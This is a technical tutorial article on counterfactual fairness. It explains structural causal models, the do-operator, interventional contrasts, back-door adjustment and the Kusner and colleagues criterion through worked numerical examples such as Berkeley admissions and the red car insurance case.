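# Counterfactual fairness and the do-operator: definition, estimation, and tests with known counterfactuals

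## Structural causal models and the do-operator

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed counterfactual fairness as a criterion for judging the predictions that computer models make about people, such as credit scores, ratings of job applicants and estimates of who will reoffend. A protected attribute, written S here and A in many papers, is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not depend. To apply the criterion to a hiring model, an auditor picks one applicant and asks whether that applicant would have received the same score had their race or sex been different. Roughly, the model is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant, the prediction has the same distribution either way. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) phrases the same question with the qualification "given what we know about them", so the applicant's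 file counts as evidence about who they are.

Nobody can look up the answer, because an applicant has only one sex and one life history. If sex affected that history, changing the applicant's sex would also change some of the schooling, test scores and past jobs in the file. To work out which entries would change, and by how much, the auditor needs a description of what determines each one. The usual form for such a description is a structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *PopResume* (2026), an audit of AI résumé screeners, builds on one.

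Y denotes the outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults, and Ŷ denotes the model's prediction or decision, such as whether the bank grants the loan. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), Y is salary and Ŷ is predicted salary. The two need separate symbols because race may affect one and not the other. For example, a society can make default more likely for one group while a bank designs a prediction that race does not affect.

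The outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ are both variables with their own equations, and a formula for Y also holds for Ŷ once the symbol is changed. However, the equation for Ŷ is the prediction rule, which an auditor with access to the model can run, while the equation for Y is a hypothesis about the world. Some authors also use Y for a prediction. In one example in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) use it for a court algorithm's high-risk label.

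### Equations, graphs and background variables

A structural causal model (SCM) has four parts in the standard definition, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, set out:

- a set of observed variables, such as sex, department and admission
- a set of background variables, U, which stand for everything outside the model that makes a difference
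- one equation for each observed variable, which computes its value from some of the other variables and some of the background variables
- a probability distribution over the background variables

The equations work like assignments in a computer program. Running them in order from given values of the background variables U determines every observed variable, so all variation between people comes from U. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) therefore treat a "unit", such as a person at a particular moment, as one setting of the background variables. This lets a causal model refer to "the same person" under different circumstances.

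Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the definition with a simplified version of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Let S be 0 for women and 1 for men. Let D be 1 if the applicant chooses a science department and 0 for arts and humanities, and let Y be 1 for admission. There are three background variables, each a random number between 0 and 1 and independent of the others: U_S, which settles the applicant's sex, U_D, an inclination towards science, and U_Y, the impression left at interview. With the coefficients that they fit to the admissions data, the equations are:

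- S = 1 if U_S is below 0.5
- D = 1 if U_D is below 0.5 + 0.2S
- Y = 1 if U_Y is below 0.1 + 0.7D

Half of the women and 70 percent of the men apply to science. The admission rate is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 45 percent for women and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 59 percent for men, which reproduces the 14-point gap that Plečko and Bareinboim report. S does not appear in the third equation, so the whole gap in this model comes from the choice of department.

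The causal graph of an SCM has a node for each observed variable and an arrow from each variable to those whose equations use it. Here it is S → D → Y. The graph doesn't show the coefficients or the form of the equations, and an arrow means only that an effect is possible. If the auditor adds an arrow from S to Y to allow for direct discrimination, the new graph is compatible both with the equations above, where the direct effect is zero, and with equations under which applying to science helps men and does nothing for women. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the assumptions are in the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow rules out a direct effect.

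Department is a mediator, a variable on a causal path from S to Y. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them correlate even if neither affects the other. Drawing a full graph of everything in a person's file is hard, so Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template called the standard fairness model. It sorts the variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, the mediators that the attribute may affect, and the confounders that it does not affect. The analyst does not have to specify the arrows within each group. For the court algorithm, with race as the attribute, they put juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge among the mediators, and age and gender among the confounders. Race does not cause age, but the two may share background causes, a possibility marked in the graph by a double-headed arrow. *PopResume* uses this template for résumé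 screening.

### Replacing one equation

The expression do(S=s) denotes an intervention in which the analyst replaces the equation for S with the fixed value s and leaves the other equations and the distribution of U unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into S and keeps every arrow out of it, so the new value can affect mediators but not confounders. P(Y|do(S=s)) is the distribution of Y that the altered equations produce over the whole population. The assumption that the other equations remain unchanged under the intervention is called autonomy, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference*.

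The ordinary conditional probability P(Y|S=s) describes the people who already have S=s, without altering anything. It can lead to the opposite conclusion from P(Y|do(S=s)), as Park and Lee (2026) show with a small medical case in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*.

A clinic has two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient's age, U, is rescaled to be uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers on treatment 0 if U is below 0.4 and on treatment 1 if U is below 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovered, because they were all too old, while 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 percent of patients on treatment 1 did. If an intervention gave every patient treatment 0, 40 percent would recover, compared with 30 percent if it gave everyone treatment 1. The worse treatment looked better in the records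 because age influenced both who received it and who recovered.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim and colleagues arrange causal questions in three layers, which they name after Pearl. The bottom layer covers what an observer sees, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, belongs to this layer. It requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in each observed group, P(Ŷ|S=0) = P(Ŷ|S=1). The middle layer covers what an intervention would do, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. The top layer covers counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a case that has already turned out one way. An example is whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

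The upper two layers are easy to confuse because both involve changing something. Wang and colleagues distinguish them with an example in which a player is offered $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, guesses heads, and loses. As an intervention, guessing heads rather than tails has no effect on expected winnings, because either guess wins half the time. The counterfactual also takes into account the evidence from this toss. The player lost, so the coin must have landed tails, and guessing tails would have won. The counterfactual effect is therefore the full $10,000.

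The auditor's question about an applicant is counterfactual. It concerns a person whose file already exists, and the file is evidence about that person in the same way that the lost bet is evidence about the coin. Experiments do not settle such questions directly because, as Pearl explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), researchers cannot re-run a drug trial on the people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. Researchers observe only one of the two results for each person and have to compute the other from the equations. However, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one layer almost never determine the answers in the layer above.

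### The running model

A model with two equations is enough to show all of this in numbers.

- S is a fair coin, 0 or 1
- U is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1), independent of S
- X = 2S + U is a test score
- Y = U is the outcome, for instance later performance in a job

The model takes its form from a car insurance example by Kusner and colleagues. An unobserved tendency to drive aggressively, U, makes people more likely to have accidents, Y, and to choose a red car, X. Members of one racial group are also more likely than others to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents. In the general version, X = αS + βU and Y = γU, where S is racial group. The model here sets α = 2 and β = γ = 1.

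The graph, including the background variable U, is S → X ← U → Y. Belonging to group 1 adds two points to a person's score, X, but doesn't affect their performance, Y. Scores average 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, with the same spread, while Y has the same distribution in both groups. The score is still informative about Y because U affects both.

The coin is independent of U, so the model contains no confounder of S. The scores of people in group 0 therefore have the same distribution as the scores everyone would have under do(S=0), which is standard normal. Observation and intervention agree here, unlike in the clinic, so any remaining gap is between them and the counterfactual.

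If an employer uses the raw score X as its prediction, the model gains the equation Ŷ = X, and X becomes a mediator between S and Ŷ. X does not mediate between S and the outcome Y, because no arrow leads from X to Y.

### A counterfactual in three steps

Suppose a person has S=1 and a score of X=2.5. Calculating what they would have scored with S=0 takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

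**Abduction** uses the evidence to work out the background variables. The score equation gives 2.5 = 2 × 1 + U, so U = 0.5.

**Action** performs do(S=0). The value 0 replaces the coin flip, and the equations for X and Y stay as they are.

**Prediction** runs the altered equations with the U from the first step. The score is X = 2 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The person would have scored 0.5 instead of 2.5, but their outcome would have been the same, since Y = U = 0.5 whatever the value of S. If the employer uses the raw score as its prediction, Ŷ also falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Because the intervention changes the prediction but not the outcome, an auditor has to specify which of the two they are examining.

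Let X₀ be the score with S set to 0, and X₁ the score with S set to 1. For a person with background value u, X₀ = u and X₁ = 2 + u. Ŷ₀ and Ŷ₁ are the corresponding predictions. Causal inference researchers call these quantities potential outcomes or potential responses.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the three steps to define a counterfactual in an SCM, not just to estimate a quantity defined independently. This definition keeps the background conditions of the actual case and changes one of the equations. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops the opposite reading, which keeps all the equations and attributes the difference to changed background conditions. Counterfactual fairness uses the standard reading. Kusner and colleagues replace the equation for S and keep what they inferred about U in the abduction step.

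Abduction gave a single number here because the equation for X has a unique solution for U. Often the evidence is weaker, and abduction gives a probability distribution for U instead. For example, if the auditor knew only that a person with S=1 had scored above 2, they could infer only that U was above 0. The counterfactual score X₀ would then have a distribution over the positive numbers, with a mean of about 0.8.

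*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that leaving out a step reduces the procedure to a lower layer. Without the action step, it only draws inferences from what the auditor has observed. Without abduction, it gives the interventional answer, which ignores the person's file. Under do(S=0), every applicant's score follows the same standard normal distribution. Abduction uses this applicant's observed 2.5 to narrow that distribution to 0.5.

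## Comparing predictions under do(S=0) and do(S=1)

An auditor who skips abduction can still compare a model's predictions in two hypothetical populations, one in which everybody has S=0 and one in which everybody has S=1. The difference between these predictions is called the interventional contrast. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) describes such population-level comparisons as a common way to avoid estimating counterfactuals for individuals. The drawback is that opposite effects on different people can cancel.

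### Means, approval rates and distributions

For a numerical prediction, the simplest contrast is the difference between two means, E[Ŷ|do(S=1)] − E[Ŷ|do(S=0)], where E is the population average. In the running model, if the employer uses the raw score as its prediction, the mean prediction is 2 under do(S=1) and 0 under do(S=0), so the contrast is 2. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019) call a decision rule "fair on average causal effect", or FACE, when this difference is zero.

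For a yes-or-no decision, the mean is just the approval rate, and the contrast becomes P(Ŷ=1|do(S=1)) − P(Ŷ=1|do(S=0)). Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, use this difference to define the total causal effect, another common name for the contrast. Suppose the employer approves everyone whose score X exceeds 1:

- Under do(S=1), X = 2 + U, which exceeds 1 when U is above −1. The approval rate is 0.841.
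- Under do(S=0), X = U, which exceeds 1 when U is above 1. The approval rate is 0.159.

The contrast is 0.683 (subtracting the rounded rates gives 0.682).

A model can have the same mean prediction under do(S=0) and do(S=1) and still approve different shares of the population. Suppose U is standard normal and the prediction is U under do(S=0) and 2U under do(S=1). Both means are 0, but a cut-off at 1 approves 16 percent of people under do(S=0) and 31 percent under do(S=1). A stricter criterion requires the whole distribution to match, P(Ŷ|do(S=0)) = P(Ŷ|do(S=1)). Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, call this population fairness, and *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) calls it interventional fairness. The second name is ambiguous because some researchers reserve it for a stronger condition, in which the analyst also intervenes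 on the other variables in the dataset, as Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) explain in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*.

When the two distributions differ, an auditor needs to measure how far apart they are. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of any function from a broad family of functions of the prediction. It also compares approval rates directly on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute there combines gender and race, so there are four interventions to compare instead of two.

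With more than two groups, an auditor can compare each group with a baseline and average the contrasts, as *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) does. That average can be zero even when the separate contrasts are not. For example, contrasts of 0.2 and −0.2 for two groups of the same size cancel out.

### The observed gap and back-door adjustment

The running model has no confounder of S, so the 0.683 contrast is also the gap an auditor would see in the employer's records. Plečko and Meinshausen assume this kind of graph, in which the protected attribute is a root (no other variable causes it) and there is no hidden confounding. Intervening on S is then equivalent to conditioning on it, and population fairness is the same as demographic parity.

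A confounder can make the gap in approval rates between do(S=1) and do(S=0) differ from the observed gap between the groups. Suppose a lender operates in two regions, and let Z be the region where a person was born and still lives, with Z=0 and Z=1 equally likely. Group 1 makes up 80 percent of the people in region 1 and 20 percent of those in region 0, so P(S=1|Z=1) = 0.8 and P(S=1|Z=0) = 0.2. The lender ignores applicants' group and approves them with probability 0.3 + 0.4Z, which is 70 percent in region 1 and 30 percent in region 0.

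Half of the population belongs to each group. By Bayes' rule, 80 percent of group 1 lives in region 1, compared with 20 percent of group 0. The approval rates in the lender's records are:

- group 1: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
- group 0: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

The observed gap is 0.24. The intervention do(S=1) puts everybody in group 1 but moves nobody to another region, because S does not affect Z. Half of the people still live in each region, so the approval rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 under do(S=0), so the interventional contrast is 0.

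This calculation is an instance of back-door adjustment. A back-door path is a route between S and Ŷ that begins with an arrow into S, here S ← Z → Ŷ. To remove its influence, the analyst finds the approval rate for each combination of group and region, then averages over regions using their shares of the whole population:

P(Ŷ=1|do(S=s)) = Σ_z P(Ŷ=1|S=s, Z=z) P(Z=z)

The ordinary conditional probability P(Ŷ=1|S=s) uses the same approval rates but weights them by P(Z=z|S=s), the shares within group s. The 0.24 gap comes entirely from that difference in weights.

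Adjustment can also reveal an effect that does not appear in the unadjusted records. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to dismiss. The attribute is whether a teacher's class started the year with low or high scores, and the confounder is whether the school is in a rich or a poor neighbourhood. In the records, the system dismisses 5.8 percent of teachers in each group. However, it dismisses 25 percent of teachers whose classes started low in rich neighbourhoods, where few classes start low. After adjustment for neighbourhood, the dismissal rate is 13 percent if every class starts low and 4.4 percent if every class starts high.

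The formula gives the interventional contrast only under several assumptions. The variables in Z must block every back-door path, so the analyst must have measured enough of the common causes of S and the prediction. Khademi and colleagues note that observational data alone can neither verify nor contradict this. Even an auditor with access to the prediction rule has to know how its inputs would respond to a change in S. Both groups must also occur at every value of Z, because otherwise the formula is missing an approval rate. Finally, one person's group must not affect another person's prediction, which fails if, for example, applicants compete for a fixed number of places.

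The analyst must also avoid adjusting for variables that S affects. In a policing example, Kusner and colleagues treat neighbourhood as an effect of race, because segregated housing influenced where people could live. If the lender's regions work that way, the arrow runs from S to Z and region is a mediator. Setting S to 1 would then change where people live, and the correct contrast would be the full 0.24. Adjusting for region would wrongly reduce it to 0. The lender's records are the same whichever way the arrow points, so the analyst needs other information to determine its direction.

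Khademi and colleagues tested their estimates on 1,000 synthetic records in which five features influenced both the attribute and the outcome, but the attribute had no effect on the outcome. Their method reweights the records to balance the groups and then fits a regression. It estimated the effect as about −10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error. The test was easy because the outcome was an exact weighted sum of the five features, and the regression included all five.

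On the Adult data, they examined recorded salaries (Y) rather than predictions and estimated that women's odds of earning more than $50,000 were 0.34 times men's. Here they adjusted for everything in the file, including weekly working hours, which sex may well affect. They acknowledge in a footnote that their estimates are probably direct effects rather than total ones. The 0.34 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the interventional contrast, even without hidden confounders.

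### Opposite effects can cancel

Even a perfectly estimated contrast can miss severe discrimination. Suppose U is a fair coin flip, independent of S, and an employer approves a person when exactly one of S and U equals 1. The employer approves the people with U=1 under do(S=0) and the people with U=0 under do(S=1). Each set is half of the population, so both approval rates are 0.5 and the contrast is 0. Yet changing a person's S would reverse the employer's decision in every case.

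Loftus and colleagues use a mirror image of this rule to show that a prediction can be highly discriminatory and still satisfy a purely interventional criterion. In a realistic version, U might record which of two jobs a person applied for, with an employer that hires only women for one and only men for the other.

The example is part of Kusner and colleagues' broader argument against replacing their criterion with equality of the two interventional distributions. That equality constrains only an average effect, so a model can satisfy it while discriminating strongly against half of the population and strongly in favour of the other half. One could reply that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but Kusner and colleagues call this reply "just a counterfactual claim in disguise", because it concerns how each person's prediction would change. They prefer to state such assumptions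 openly in a causal model. Their logical point seems right, but stating the assumptions openly does not make them any easier to check.

### Conditioning on the score

One remedy is to compute the contrast separately for each subgroup. This works if S does not affect the variable that defines the subgroups, because each contrast then compares the same people under do(S=0) and do(S=1). In the example with two jobs, if U is in the records, the contrast is 1 among people with U=0 and −1 among people with U=1, so the discrimination is obvious.

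The test score X in the running model is different, because S affects it. Suppose the employer recovers U from the file by subtracting 2 from the scores of group 1, and uses Ŷ = U as its prediction. Changing S does not change U, so nobody's prediction depends on their group. Now consider the contrast among people who score x after the intervention:

E[Ŷ|do(S=1), X=x] − E[Ŷ|do(S=0), X=x]

A person who scores x has U = x − 2 under do(S=1) and U = x under do(S=0). The difference is (x − 2) − x = −2, which looks like a penalty for belonging to group 1.

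The two terms describe different people. The applicant from the previous section, with S=1 and a score of 2.5, has U = 0.5 and receives a prediction of 0.5. The second term describes people who score 2.5 under do(S=0), who have U = 2.5 and receive a prediction of 2.5. If S had been 0 for the original applicant, the score would have been 0.5, and the prediction would still have been 0.5.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the employer uses the raw score, Ŷ = X, everyone's prediction is two points higher under do(S=1) than under do(S=0). But the prediction is x both for people who score x under do(S=0) and for people who score x under do(S=1), so the conditional contrast is 0.

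| Prediction rule | Contrast over the population | Contrast given X=x | Change for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ŷ = U | 0 | −2 | 0 |

An auditor who relied on the conditional contrast would judge the rule that depends on S to be fair and the one that does not to be unfair. The contrast over the whole population gives the right answer for both rules, but only because S has the same effect on everyone in this example.

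Kusner and colleagues present a similar calculation in their supplement and conclude that the conditional contrast will generally be non-zero even for a counterfactually fair prediction, but they still call the contrast a valid tool for decision analysis. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, who co-wrote the earlier paper, accepts that each term is meaningful on its own. For example, a controller who set S in the past and now observes X=x can use E[Ŷ|do(S=s), X=x] to decide whether to correct course. But he calls the difference between the two terms "non-sensical" as a causal effect, because the same person would not generally have X=x under both interventions.

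The same problem affects audits that match people on recorded features. To estimate the effect on women alone, Khademi and colleagues pair each woman with a man who has similar features, and use his salary as the salary she would have had as a man. If sex influenced some of those features, his salary is a poor estimate of hers. In the running model, pairing people with equal scores and comparing their values of Ŷ = U would again give −2.

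The individual-level criterion also uses X, but it conditions on the score before changing S, which leaves the score free to move.

### When the contrast is enough

Some questions are about populations. Suppose a school district wants to know how many more teachers the system described by Makhlouf and colleagues would dismiss if every class started the year with low scores rather than high ones. The answer is the interventional contrast, about 86 more per 1,000 teachers. The district can plan for that many vacancies without knowing which teachers would keep their jobs in one case and lose them in the other.

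The contrast is also a one-way test of individual fairness. If changing S left every person's prediction unchanged, the two population distributions would be identical. So if the causal assumptions behind the estimate are correct, a non-zero contrast proves that the prediction changes for at least some people. A contrast of zero doesn't show whether any individual's prediction changes.

For yes-or-no decisions, the relation to the switch rate is simple. Let p be the share of people who would be successful only with S=1, and q the share who would be successful only with S=0. Then:

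- interventional contrast = p − q
- switch rate = p + q

The contrast and the switch rate have the same size when p or q is zero, so that all effects run in one direction. This holds in the running model with approval above 1. People with U between −1 and 1 pass only with S=1, and nobody passes only with S=0, because S=1 adds two points to every score. The switch rate is therefore 0.683, the same as the contrast. In the coin example, p and q are both 0.5, which gives a contrast of 0 and a switch rate of 1.

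Makhlouf and colleagues give an intermediate case, a made-up table of 24 job applicants that lists each person's hiring decision both as a woman and as a man. Four applicants would get the job only as women and one only as a man. The contrast is 3/24, or 12.5 percentage points in favour of women, while the switch rate is 5/24, or about 21 percent. Because the contrast is an average, it does not show that one woman loses a job because of her sex.

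Monotonicity is the assumption that effects run in one direction. Silva discusses it for a disability that limits how long a student can work each day. In that case, it means that no student would have scored lower without the disability. Monotonicity is plausible for some attributes but much less so for others, such as sex when some employers prefer men and others prefer women. An auditor can refute it by finding two subgroups, defined by variables that S does not affect, whose contrasts have opposite signs. Failing to find such subgroups does not confirm monotonicity, because opposite effects may still cancel within each subgroup, and the two approval rates alone are consistent with a range of switch rates.

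The main advantage of comparing predictions under do(S=0) and do(S=1) is that it requires weaker assumptions. Loftus and colleagues point out that a group-level effect does not require a joint distribution for outcomes that nobody can observe together, such as one applicant's score as a man and as a woman.

Before training a model, Plečko and Meinshausen replace each woman's recorded education with the level held by a man of the same rank among men. For example, a woman with more education than 60 percent of women receives the level that exceeds 60 percent of men. They then adjust variables further along the causal graph, such as salary, in the same way. If people would keep their rank after a change of sex, a model trained on the adjusted data makes the same prediction for each person under either sex. Otherwise, this individual guarantee fails, but the model still satisfies population fairness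 if the causal graph is correct.

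## The counterfactual fairness criterion

Kusner and colleagues turn the question about a single applicant into an equation, Definition 5 of their paper. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and protected attribute s that can occur,

P(Ŷ_s = y | X=x, S=s) = P(Ŷ_s′ = y | X=x, S=s)

for every possible prediction y and every value s′ that S can take.

- X=x and S=s make up the person's actual file.
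- Ŷ_s is the prediction after do(S=s). Since S already equals s, this intervention changes nothing, and the left side is the distribution of the prediction the person actually gets.
- Ŷ_s′ is the prediction after do(S=s′), once the change in S has also altered the features that S affects.
- Because the equation holds for every y, the whole distributions have to match, not just their averages.

The condition after the bar is the same on both sides because it identifies the person. The abduction step uses it as evidence about the person's background variables, and that evidence does not change when the auditor imagines a different S. If the condition on the right had S=s′, the equation would compare the applicant with members of the other group who have the same features. The condition does not fix the score itself. In the running model, the applicant with S=1 and X=2.5 scores 0.5 under do(S=0).

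The condition omits both the outcome Y, which is unknown when the model makes its prediction, and the prediction itself. In a textbook, Pearl and co-authors also condition on the actual decision and ask how likely it is that the decision would have been different. Kusner and colleagues think this is useful for assessing an existing decision process but less natural for a predictor that has yet to be designed, because it treats the prediction as evidence about the person.

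### From single files to the population

The Berkeley admissions model shows how the definition works when a file leaves some uncertainty about the background variables. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) restates the criterion for this case, with the choice of department in the place of X. Take a woman who applied to arts. In the model, her inclination towards science, U_D, lies between 0.5 and 1. As a man she would have chosen science if U_D were below 0.7, which has a probability of 0.4. Her chance of admission would then have been 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 38 percent instead of 10 percent. The same steps give the other rows:

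| Applicant | Actual chance of admission | Chance had their sex been different |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, arts | 10% | 38% |
| Woman, science | 80% | 80% |
| Man, arts | 10% | 10% |
| Man, science | 80% | 60% |

The criterion has to hold in every row, so admissions in this model are not counterfactually fair. (Path-specific versions of the criterion let an auditor exempt an effect that runs through a choice such as this one.)

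Half of the women apply to arts, so the average change for women is half of 28 points, or 14 points. For men it is 70 percent of 20 points, which is also 14. This is the interventional contrast, and the calculation suggests a general proof that a counterfactually fair prediction has a contrast of zero. For a binary S, the criterion states that in every file

P(Ŷ₀ = y | X=x, S=s) = P(Ŷ₁ = y | X=x, S=s).

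Multiply both sides by P(X=x | S=s) and add up over x. The features drop out:

P(Ŷ₀ = y | S=s) = P(Ŷ₁ = y | S=s).

Then multiply by P(S=s) and add up over the two groups:

P(Ŷ₀ = y) = P(Ŷ₁ = y).

These are the distributions of the prediction under do(S=0) and do(S=1), so they are equal. The proof makes no assumption about confounding. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* uses a similar argument but adds the assumption that S has no confounder, and concludes that the observed groups also have equal admission rates.

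A contrast of zero does not imply counterfactual fairness. The employer who approves a person when exactly one of S and U equals 1 has a contrast of zero, yet changing S would reverse every decision.

### Predictions that S cannot reach

Kusner and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it is computed only from variables that S does not affect, directly or through other variables. Checking this condition is less work than checking every possible file.

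To see why, let W be a non-descendant of S. The intervention do(S=s) replaces only the equation for S. None of the equations that determine W uses S, so any given setting of the background variables produces the same W under do(S=s) and do(S=s′). Abduction gives both sides of the criterion the same distribution over those settings. W therefore has the same distribution on both sides, and so does any function of W.

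Background variables qualify too, since nothing in the model causes them. In the running model, every function of U is counterfactually fair, including useless ones. Silva points out that a predictor that flips a coin also satisfies the criterion. The criterion limits the information that a prediction may carry but doesn't require the prediction to be accurate.

The lender from the previous section, which looks only at an applicant's region, also passes if group does not affect region, even though its approval rates differ by 24 points between the groups.

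The lemma even lets a model use variables that cause S. If race is the protected attribute, for example, the model may use the race of the applicant's mother. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd should add the mother's race to the protected attributes. Plečko and Bareinboim read this suggestion as a requirement to measure and protect every ancestor of S, and criticise it as unrealistic. Silva replies that it was never a requirement, though he accepts blame for the confusing paragraph. The definition supports him because it takes the choice of protected attributes as given.

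Lemma 1 gives a sufficient condition. A prediction may also use variables that S affects, as long as the effects of S cancel out.

### The red car

Such a cancellation occurs in the car insurance example on which the running model is based. The insurer wants to predict accidents, Y, and observes the colour of the car, X, and the driver's race, S. It could adopt the apparently cautious policy of leaving race out of the inputs, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness.

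With the running model's numbers, X = 2S + U and Y = U. A least-squares regression of Y on X alone has a slope equal to the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, the variance of U. The variance of X is 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2. The slope is therefore 0.5, and since X averages 1 and Y averages 0, the prediction is

Ŷ = 0.5X − 0.5.

Changing S from 0 to 1 raises X by 2 and the prediction by 1 for everyone. The applicant with S=1 and X=2.5 gets a prediction of 0.75 but would have got −0.25 with S=0. On average the model predicts 0.5 for group 1 and −0.5 for group 0, although the true average is 0 in both groups. In the insurance version, one racial group pays more because its members tend to prefer different cars.

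A regression on both X and S gives

Ŷ = X − 2S = U.

The regression produces the rule from the previous section, which subtracts 2 from the scores of group 1. This predictor is counterfactually fair and more accurate than the regression on X alone: its mean squared error is zero, against 0.5. S does not affect the outcome in this world, but removing it from the inputs makes the predictor unfair.

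When S is used correctly, a person from group 1 gets a lower prediction than someone outside the group with the same score. The direction is reversed in Silva's example, where a disability can only lower a student's grades. If a counterfactually fair prediction rises with both the grades a student would get with the disability and those they would get without it, it will rate a disabled candidate at least as highly as a non-disabled candidate with the same actual grades.

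Adding S to a regression does not produce a fair predictor in general. It works here because S does not affect Y. Kusner and colleagues give two variations in which it fails:

- **S affects the outcome directly.** In their example, discrimination affects how well graduates do after university. If Y = U + S, the regression on X and S gives X − S, which equals U + S. The prediction moves by 1 when S changes.
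- **X affects the outcome.** In their policing example, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood makes a recorded arrest more likely. If Y = U + X, the regression gives 2X − 2S, which equals 2U + 2S. The prediction moves by 2.

In both cases the regression is unfair because it predicts Y perfectly. If prejudice makes one group more likely to default on loans, an accurate forecast of default is not counterfactually fair, and Kusner and colleagues would have the bank predict from U instead. Silva acknowledges that the higher risk is real and that an applicant who gets the loan may struggle with debt. He suggests that lenders could still use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases. The criterion does not determine who should bear the cost when a loan fails, but Silva suggests that public or charitable funds could share it.

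### Changing only the recorded attribute

An auditor with access to a model can run a much simpler test, the attribute swap. The auditor changes the entry for S in the file, leaves every other entry alone, and runs the model again. On the two regressions this test reverses both verdicts:

| Prediction rule | Actual prediction (S=1, X=2.5) | After the attribute swap (S=0, X=2.5) | Counterfactual prediction (S=0, X=0.5) |
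|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = 0.5X − 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Ŷ = X − 2S | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Any model that doesn't take S as an input, including the regression on X alone, passes the swap test automatically. The fair predictor fails it by two points. The swapped file could exist, but it would belong to someone with U = 2.5, for whom a higher prediction is correct.

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes the same point about a loan applicant whose file lists age, gender, marital status and ethnicity. Changing only the gender entry would ignore the connections between the features and make counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness, the rule that similar people should get similar predictions.

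Swapping only the entry for S tests whether the model's prediction depends on that entry. If S affects none of the other inputs, it can affect the prediction only through that entry, so the swap gives the correct counterfactual.

### Equal distributions or equal predictions

The definition requires the prediction to have the same distribution under s and s′. Kusner and colleagues also write down a stricter version, under which the two predictions must coincide:

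P(Ŷ_s = Ŷ_s′ | X=x, S=s) = 1.

The versions can differ when the prediction involves randomness. Suppose a school decides whether to admit each applicant by tossing a fair coin. Everyone has a 50 percent chance of admission whatever their S, so the lottery is counterfactually fair. If the coin lands the same way under S=0 and S=1, no decision changes and the stricter version holds too. If the tosses under S=0 and S=1 are independent, the decision changes for half of all applicants, a switch rate of 0.5.

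Kusner and colleagues prefer the original version, partly because they doubt that adding an independent source of randomness is unfair. That seems reasonable for a lottery, where nobody's chances depend on S. However, a switch rate of zero corresponds to the stricter version. An auditor who measures the switch rate of a randomised model therefore has to use the same random numbers in both runs, or the model's noise will look like discrimination.

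Randomness can also enter through the features. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) draws fresh noise for each counterfactual instead of reusing the noise that generated the actual record. So setting S to its actual value gives a variable with the right distribution but generally does not reproduce the person's actual data.

The two versions of the criterion agree for a model that computes its output from X and S without randomness. X and S then determine the actual prediction, so the left side of the criterion puts all its probability on one value. The right side matches it only if the counterfactual prediction equals that value with probability 1.

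### Is it a criterion about individuals?

Kusner and colleagues present their definition as a standard for the treatment of individuals, but Plečko and Bareinboim dispute this. They distinguish a unit-level criterion, Ŷ_s(u) = Ŷ_s′(u) for every setting u of the background variables, from a probabilistic one that compares distributions given a file. The original paper's notation, Ŷ_{S←s}(U), seems to them to mix the two, because the prediction is fixed once u is known and needs no probability or conditioning.

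They then prove that the probabilistic criterion concerns an average. For a given file, the differences Ŷ_s(u) − Ŷ_s′(u) for all u that fit the file, weighted by the probability of each u, must sum to zero, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

Silva answers that the capital U in the notation denotes a random variable, so the original definition was always the probabilistic one. He still calls it an individual-level criterion because both sides of the equation describe the same person under two values of S. He concedes that the distributions can match while Ŷ_s(u) and Ŷ_s′(u) differ, but says this happens only in "essentially useless scenarios", such as a predictor that uses a separate source of noise for each value of S.

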